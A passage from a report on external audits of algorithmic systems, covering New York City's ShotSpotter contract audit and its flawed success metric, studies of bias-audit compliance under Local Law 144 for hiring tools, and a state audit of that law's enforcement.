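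An unconfirmed alert may still have been a real gunshot, because somebody may have fired into the air and driven off, or picked up the shell casings. The police department objected that its figures covered only what officers found at first, and that later evidence might confirm more shootings. But it did not track later confirmations, so nobody could tell how many there were.

The contract measured something else. It set a target of 90 per cent for this score:

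**score = alerts ÷ (alerts + shootings missed + shootings dismissed as other noise)**

Every alert counts as a success, even if the noise was a firework. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and dismissed 5 more, so it scored 105 ÷ 135, or 78 per cent. If it had sent another 165 alerts, all of them false, it would have scored 270 ÷ 300, or 90 per cent, and met the target. Nothing in the audit suggests the company did this, but a contract should not reward false alerts.

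The score would be very different if it counted only confirmed shootings. The highest share of alerts confirmed in any month the auditors examined citywide was a fifth. If that share of the 105 alerts had been confirmed, ShotSpotter would have detected 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41 per cent.

In 2022, ShotSpotter met the contract's target everywhere except Manhattan, where it fell short in eight of the 12 months. If it missed the target in a borough in at least two months of a quarter, it owed a credit of two weeks' fees for that borough, about 15 per cent of the quarter's bill. False alarms did not count towards this penalty.

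ShotSpotter replied that the auditors had focused on the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive. The police similarly argued that the system is valuable because it gets officers to a shooting quickly and tells them exactly where to go. The audit's findings partly support this. Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, so without ShotSpotter the police might not have learned of them, or might have learned later. Officers also arrived 1 minute 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after a 911 call about shots outdoors. Public data had suggested a much larger advantage of five minutes, though callers may wait before they dial, which the measured difference may not capture.

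A fair test would count both the shootings ShotSpotter found and the time officers lost on other alerts. The police already had most of this data but had never combined it.

The auditors found that ShotSpotter's invoices were accurate, so an audit of the bills alone would have missed the problem. They could not fully check where the sensors were, because the company does not give the police the exact locations. A privacy audit that ShotSpotter commissioned in 2019 had recommended keeping the locations secret, which made this part of the later audit harder.

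The Comptroller recommended that the police not renew the contract at the end of 2024 without a more thorough evaluation. The department refused, arguing that losing ShotSpotter could endanger the public and police officers. The department did agree to keep monitoring the 90 per cent target.

### New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City requires audits of some hiring tools rather than leaving the decision to the customer. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias in the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or how often it scores them above the median. Employers must publish a summary and notify candidates.

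Most employers rent these tools from vendors, but the law places its duties on the employer. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), employers and their auditors typically don't have direct access to the vendor's software and training data.

For that study, 155 students spent up to half an hour each on employers' websites, looking for the required documents as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had published an audit.

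These numbers cannot show how many employers broke the law, because an employer that published no audit might not use such a tool, or might use it in a way the law does not cover. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore rent the same tool and only one of them would need an audit, but an outsider who found no report on either website could not tell which. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

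The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The city could solve much of the problem by requiring every employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, to explain why.

#### What the published audits leave out

In the published audits, only nine of 386 ratios between groups' selection or scoring rates were below the American benchmark of 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law does not forbid a biased tool, but a bad result could help somebody sue the employer for discrimination under other laws. Employers may therefore see a fine of up to $1,500 a day as the smaller risk.

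In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 bias audits they could find up to November 2024. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. Some employers and auditors had erased earlier results by posting a new audit at the same web address, and the city keeps no public archive.

Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing information about applicants could hide a problem. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. It also selects 40 of 200 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 200 were women, the true rate for women would be 265 out of 700, and the ratio would fall to 0.76. An audit that excluded these applicants could miss the difference even if its arithmetic were correct.

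#### An audit of the enforcers

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

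The agency relied mainly on complaints, so the auditors tested the complaints system by phoning the city's hotline. Three quarters of their test calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

Before the audit came out, the agency's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the agency had received few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Given the hotline results, the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool if they do not know that an employer used it. Mayuga acknowledged that her agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources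 for the law.

The agency accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to look for violations beyond those people reported. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found. *Null Compliance* had faulted the law for giving the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that the agency had this power and rarely used it.

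The city has since put more money into enforcement. Under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, the agency has set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). In October the agency proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under consumer protection law by blaming technology they used. If adopted, the rule would give companies a stronger reason to check their vendors.

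### Where the access came from

| Check | Source of access | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's audit of Flock | A state official's legal powers | Flock paused its federal pilots |
| Atlanta's audit of its police | The customer's own search logs | Further investigation and monthly audits |
| Fox 32's report on Chicago | Logs that reporters requested | Public questions about the lack of city rules |
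| The city's ShotSpotter audit | The city charter | The police rejected the main recommendation |
| Studies of hiring audits | Reports that employers had to publish | No direct sanction |
| The state's audit of hiring-law enforcement | The State Comptroller's audit of a city agency | The agency accepted most recommendations |

Atlanta comes closest to a customer using its own audit right, but it was checking its officers rather than Flock. The other reviewers relied on public powers or public documents, which a private insurer's patients would not have. None of the checks in the table began with a leak, though campaigners published Flock's email to its customers about the log.

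Reviewers with good evidence could not always force a change. The ShotSpotter auditors produced the most precise figures of any of these reviewers but could only make recommendations. Giannoulias just had to determine whether CBP had access, but he could order a company to change its system. CMS also had power over the WISeR operators when it wrote to them, because it could withhold their pay.

These cases are not a representative sample of operators. Police technology attracts journalists and campaigners, and public-records laws let them see documents that a private company would keep confidential. Reviewers often start where they already suspect a problem, and an audit that finds nothing may go unreported. For hiring tools, published audits probably make faults look rarer than they are, because employers can keep bad results to themselves. The share of these audits that found faults is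 therefore weak evidence of how many operators have them.

It is also unclear from the cases how often business customers use the audit clauses in their contracts with AI and cloud suppliers. To find out, we would need suppliers to disclose how many customers have such a clause, how many asked for an audit in a given year, and how many of those audits took place. A low number of requests could mean that customers were satisfied with assurance reports, or that they could not afford an inspection. A large gap between requests and completed audits would be more worrying, because the customers who asked had already decided that the reports were not enough.
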